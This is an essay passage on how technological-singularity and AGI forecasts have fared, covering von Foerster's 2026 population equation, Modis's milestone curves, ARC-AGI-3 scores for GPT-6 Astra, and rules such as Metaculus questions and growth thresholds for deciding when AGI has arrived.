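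The assumed trend can matter even more. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had followed something closer to a hyperbola, which went to infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Grace noticed that the curve implies a singularity in ship size, and that little happened when the date came. Apparently, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

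A jump doesn't have to start a new era. The Pyramid of Djoser began a burst of building that raised the height record from 13 metres to over 146 in about a century, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years afterwards. Still, 15 of the 38 trends had sharp changes in the rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace thought this could be important, because a jump would then be a sign of more fast progress to come, but she had checked it only quickly.

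The study's base rate is biased because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and it described its rates as a loose upper limit. On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per year. By the counting formula, that gives any one trend about a 10 per cent chance of such a jump in the next century. If the 38 trends were independent, the chance of a jump in at least one of them would be about 98 per cent. A forecaster is therefore much more likely to be right when predicting a large jump in some technology than when naming the technology in advance.

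## How dated forecasts fared, and whether definitions fixed in advance help

Naming a date in advance is riskier still, and several of the dates that singularity forecasters have named are now in the past.

### The day population was to become infinite

The best-known dated forecast was for Friday 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot put that date in the title of a 1960 paper in the journal Science. They wrote that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

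Most animals compete with each other, so a crowded population usually grows more slowly. Von Foerster and his students suggested that people differ because they communicate and cooperate, and a larger population may therefore be better at keeping its members alive. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, written the day before the date arrived, draws the contrast with bacteria, which multiply exponentially in ideal conditions but can't think. If von Foerster was right, the growth rate should rise as the population does. He and his students fitted an equation of this kind to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. With t as the year, the result was

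population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The population curve behind the forecast for 13 November 2026 is nearly the same kind of hyperbola as Korotayev's for the pace of history. It gives 2.8 billion people for the start of 1960, when there were about 3 billion. It gives 6.9 billion for the start of 2000 and about 17 billion for 2016. For 2026 it gives about 200 billion, but the true figure was about 8.3 billion. On such a curve, the population doubles in roughly half the time left before the forecast date, so it should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

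The three had some reason for confidence in 1960. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his day, could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But this shows only that the pattern had held for a long time, and it ended soon after 1960.

Sources disagree about when the world's population diverged from the curve. Korotayev dates the divergence to the early 1970s. According to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern found that the curve was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the real population fell behind it from about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway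 to the forecast date. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the divergence to around 2000.

Most of the disagreement disappears if population size is separated from growth rate. The curve required growth of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 1.9 per cent in 1975 and 3 per cent in 1993. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and fell to about 1.5 per cent by 1993. The growth rate dropped below what the curve required in the mid-1970s, but the population was already above the curve and stayed there for nearly twenty more years. A bibliography kept by Stuart Umpleby, of George Washington University, lists a 1987 item from Science titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which appeared when the growth rate had been below the required rate for a decade.

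Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen also pointed out that the paper gives an error of five and a half years either way, which makes a range from 2021 to 2032. An uneventful 13 November therefore doesn't refute the estimate, but the size of the population does, because it is about a twenty-fifth of what the curve gave for the start of 2026. The error range also assumes that the equation is right. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve reaching infinity around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, fits the historical figures reasonably well too.

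Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that the 1960 paper was tongue-in-cheek and that its discussion of population control shows von Foerster did not expect a doomsday. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) had said much the same. Von Foerster's paper proposed roughly halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

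This is a good defence of von Foerster, who had made the forecast conditional on past growth continuing, but a weaker defence of the equation. The paper also gave a reason to expect growth to accelerate, namely that larger populations in closer contact would grow faster. After the 1960s people were more numerous and better connected than ever, but they had fewer children.

However one reads the paper, critics could check its forecast against population counts, and nobody could defend it by calling some other event of 2026 the singularity. A forecast of a turning point leaves more room to choose which event qualifies. Korotayev, whose fitted curves ended in 2027 and 2029, has said that a singularity already occurred in 2018. Modis also had reason to look for a turning point in 2018, but found none.

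### Modis and the missing milestones

The two curves that Modis fitted in 2002 implied very different dates for future milestones. He dated the Internet to 1995. The exponential curve put the next three milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, after gaps of 13.4, 6.3 and 3 years, and all later ones by about 2020. The logistic curve put the next one 38 years after the Internet, in 2033.

| Published | Milestones since the Internet, according to Modis | Next milestone on the logistic curve |
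|---|---|---|
| 2002 | None yet | 2033 |
| 2020 | None | About 2033 |
| 2022 | None | 2033, then 2078 |
| 2023 | AI | About 2052 |
| 2025 | AI, dated 2023 | 2050 to 2052 |
| 2026 | AI, dated 2023 | About 2050 |

In 2020, Modis observed that the exponential curve had predicted three milestones by then and that nobody had seen any. He took this as confirmation that the idea of a singularity was unnecessary. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, his 2022 journal article, raised the number of missing milestones to five. He wrote that there had been many small milestones in the previous 25 years, but "nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy".

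This is strong evidence against the exponential curve, even though Modis was assessing his own forecasts. A supporter of the curve could have proposed the smartphone as the milestone for 2008 and the first program to beat a professional at Go as the one for 2015. But the curve then predicted milestones every few months and finally every few days, and no choice of events could have supplied that many.

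The logistic forecast is harder to assess. A November 2023 preprint by Modis, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, added AI to the list of milestones. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) dated it to 2023 and remarked that it had come ten years earlier than forecast. Modis deserves some credit for having named AI in 2020 as part of what might arrive around 2033. But 2023 is 15 years after the exponential curve's first date and ten years before the logistic curve's, so the closer forecast was still off by about a quarter of the interval it predicted. He had never said how large an error would count as a failure. In 2020 he counted the absence of milestones as support for his curve, and in 2025 he took an early milestone as reinforcing his conclusion that complexity was at its peak.

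He also had not said what would count as a success. In 2022 he suggested that the 2033 milestone would be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars. He added that some scientists might prefer the two gloomy entries he had once left off Boyer's list, one for 2033 and the other for 2078. He later made AI a milestone by itself and moved bioengineering and nanotechnology to the cluster he expects around 2050, which also includes neuroscience and quantum computing. With so many possibilities, 2033 could hardly have passed without something that qualified.

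### One more entry on the list

The most recent version of the table, in Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, has 14 milestones, starting with fire. The last four are:

- modern physics and its inventions, such as the telephone and the aeroplane, in 1903
- nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, in 1949
- the Internet and genome sequencing, in 1995
- AI, big data and social media, in 2023

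The gaps between the turning points are 46, 46 and 28 years. Adding the smartphone in 2007, the year of the first iPhone, splits the 28-year gap into 12 and 16, making the sequence 46, 46, 12 and 16.

Since Modis measures complexity as the inverse of the gap, the Internet's figure would rise from 1/28 (0.036) to 1/12 (0.083). His fitted curve never goes above about 0.038, so he would have to fit another. The longer list might also support his argument that a slowdown is coming, because its gaps are already getting longer and complexity peaked with the Internet. On the present list, the last gap is the shortest, and only the fitted curve implies a slowdown.

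There is a reasonable case for the extra entry. Modis dates a milestone to the time when society began to feel its effects significantly. By that rule, social media hardly belongs in 2023, since Facebook had a billion users in 2012. That year, Modis published a story about someone telling him that Facebook was as important as the Internet and should be on his list. He asked whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was. He also wondered whether the acceleration might be a matter of perception, because people forget more of the distant past. He retold the story in a 2025 paper whose last milestone includes social media.

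The ranking of AI is equally sensitive to small differences. AI has no gap after it yet, so Modis estimates its complexity from his curve. The 2025 paper does this with all 128 events he had collected and again with the 56 he considered major. The first version puts the next milestone in 2052, a gap of 29 years, and the second puts it in 2050, a gap of 27. The gap after the Internet was 28 years, so AI ranks slightly below the Internet in the first version and slightly above it in the second. The 2023 preprint predicted that AI would add somewhat less complexity than the Internet and the 2026 paper predicts that it will add more, but this change is very little evidence about AI itself.

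Modis defends his selection by arguing that the greatest milestones are likely to be remembered, so forgetting should have little effect on a list of only 14. The forecast also depends mainly on the six entries since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything of that rank. The earlier entries make little difference. The new list puts the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago, more than twice as far back as the old one, and this hardly affects the fit. He also thinks it unlikely that a recent milestone has gone unrecognised, because people recognised the Internet and AI instantly and saw the importance of nuclear energy before it existed.

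He is probably right that nobody has forgotten an event as large as the steam engine. But a list can also wrongly include recent events that seemed important at the time and later turn out to be smaller. In the State Department archive, most of the cables that looked historic at the time turned out not to be. His forecast also uses only the last six entries, and therefore five gaps, which is why a single entry, the smartphone, can change it so much.

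To offset the subjectivity of the list, Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two of them and two other scientists each proposed one or two additions to a list he showed them, and he took this as tacit approval of the rest. Three of the main sources were old: Sagan's calendar, Boyer's list, and one that Modis had made with a colleague. The fourth was a set of 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. ChatGPT is an odd source for a list that ends with AI, and it can't correct a bias towards recent events because it learned from the writing of our contemporaries.

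### Announcing a turning point from inside it

Some people now apply the singularity label to the present. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". In a September 2026 paper, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others wrote that an intelligence explosion had not yet occurred.

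Both statements could be true, although they sound opposed and Altman's own chief scientist signed the second, just as an aeroplane can have started its take-off without having left the ground. They differ more in how people could check them. Altman's is a narrative sentence in Danto's sense, and a stall in 2028 would make it false. The joint paper's claim is about what has happened so far, so people can check it now if they agree on how fast a machine must improve for the improvement to count as an explosion.

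OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within days the business publication Expansión ran an article headlined "AGI has arrived", while the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such claims, disputed that Astra was AGI. This dispute should have been easier to settle, because AGI is supposed to be something a system either has or lacks now.

Part of the excitement was about ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles and passes on the model's moves, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI-designed features for managing what the model keeps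 in view. The foundation treats the first score as the fair comparison with other models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

Both scores are accurate. Someone who wants to know what the model can do unaided will prefer the lower one, and someone who wants to know what a customer could do with it may prefer the higher. The puzzles and marking rules were fixed in advance, but people could still disagree about whether they were testing the model alone or the model with its equipment. Even a perfect score under either arrangement would leave open whether solving such puzzles amounts to general intelligence.

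### Rules written before the event

Forecasters try to prevent such arguments with a resolution criterion, a rule written in advance for deciding whether the event has happened. Four such rules are currently in use or under discussion, and each removes different judgements from the forecast while introducing others.

| Rule | Judgement it removes | Judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A system passes a fixed list of tests (Metaculus) | Whether a system seems general enough | Which tests to list, and how to run them |
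| Most members of a panel agree that AGI exists (Forecasting Research Institute) | Which tests matter | Who sits on the panel, and how each member reads the definition |
| AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace for a sustained period (Anthropic) | Whether progress feels different | What to measure, from what starting point, and for how long |
| Growth of world output passes a threshold | Which inventions were important | How to value new goods and correct old statistics |

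Metaculus, a forecasting site, has two questions on AGI with different lists of requirements. For "weakly general" AI, a single system has to pass a type of Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human), solve a set of puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, do well in the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old Atari game. The harder question requires a longer and more adversarial conversation, high marks in programming and a wide range of academic subjects, and the ability to assemble a complicated model car. On 26 July 2026, the site's forecast was August 2028 for the first list and October 2032 for the second. About 1,800 people had forecast on one question and about 1,900 on the other. The four-year gap comes largely from the difference in requirements.

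A list of tests fixed in advance keeps people from changing the criteria to suit the results, but it also prevents them from correcting a bad choice. Its writers had to guess years ahead which tests would remain hard for anything short of AGI. Systems may pass most of the tests and still be poor at ordinary office work, or a very capable system may fail to qualify because nobody has tested it on the model car.

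The Forecasting Research Institute relies on a panel of experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting to judge whether AGI has arrived. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked them whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists before 2100. Its definition is demanding, requiring a system to be better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert put the chance at 80 per cent and the median year, if it happens, at 2050. Together these imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The forecasters with good records gave a median year of 2047.

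The difference between 2032 and 2050 comes at least partly from how AGI is defined, because doing better than most radiologists, judges and novelists is a much higher bar than any exam. Some of it may also reflect disagreement about how fast AI is improving, since different people answered and the institute has said elsewhere that its median expert seems to be underestimating progress substantially. A panel can take account of things that no test covers, but its result depends on its members. Their idea of AGI may change as they get used to better machines, and those who forecast are partly predicting their own future opinions.

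Anthropic's rule uses a rate and so avoids the question of what intelligence is, but its result depends on which years are used as the baseline. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI systems into one index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, just short of a doubling. Measured against the pace of 2024 and 2025, there has been almost no acceleration, because the index has kept rising by 14 or 15 points a year. The same data therefore come close to meeting a twofold test with the earlier baseline but fall far short with the later one. Twice as many points a year also need not mean twice as much progress, because points on such an index are not units like metres.

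A company that applies such a rule to itself must also decide what to count and how to rate it. Anthropic says that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figure depends on what counts as "leading" a piece of work, and Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. To verify the figure, an outsider would need access to the work and a way of rating it without Claude.

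World output is the measure that depends least on anyone's opinion of AI. Davidson, for example, called growth explosive if it exceeded 30 per cent a year, which would double the economy in under three years. That is so far above the present rate of about 3 per cent that disputes over measurement would seldom matter. However, a recovery from disaster could also pass the threshold. If output fell by a quarter in one year and returned to its old level in the next, it would have grown by 33 per cent in the second year. The rule should therefore count only growth beyond the previous peak.

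The main drawback of the growth rule is that it identifies turning points late. If the threshold is a tenfold fall in the doubling time of world output, the Industrial Revolution met it only when the doubling time had fallen from 900 years to 90, which is growth of about 0.8 per cent a year. The world economy probably reached that pace in the first half or the middle of the nineteenth century, two or three generations after Toynbee's starting date. Modern statistics would show a jump within a year or two, but a forecaster who wants a warning would still have to watch a measure that changes earlier, such as Anthropic's, and accept more false alarms.

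Forecasters could fix in advance who will judge a milestone forecast like Modis's, and when. In 2002 he could have arranged for a group of historians to vote in 2053, without seeing his curve, on whether any event between 2028 and 2038 was as important as the Internet. AI in 2023 would then have missed the window by five years, whatever Modis thought of it. Waiting until 2053 would give the voters time to forget the smaller events of the 2030s. They would still be judging importance, though, and a group voting in 2153 might decide differently.
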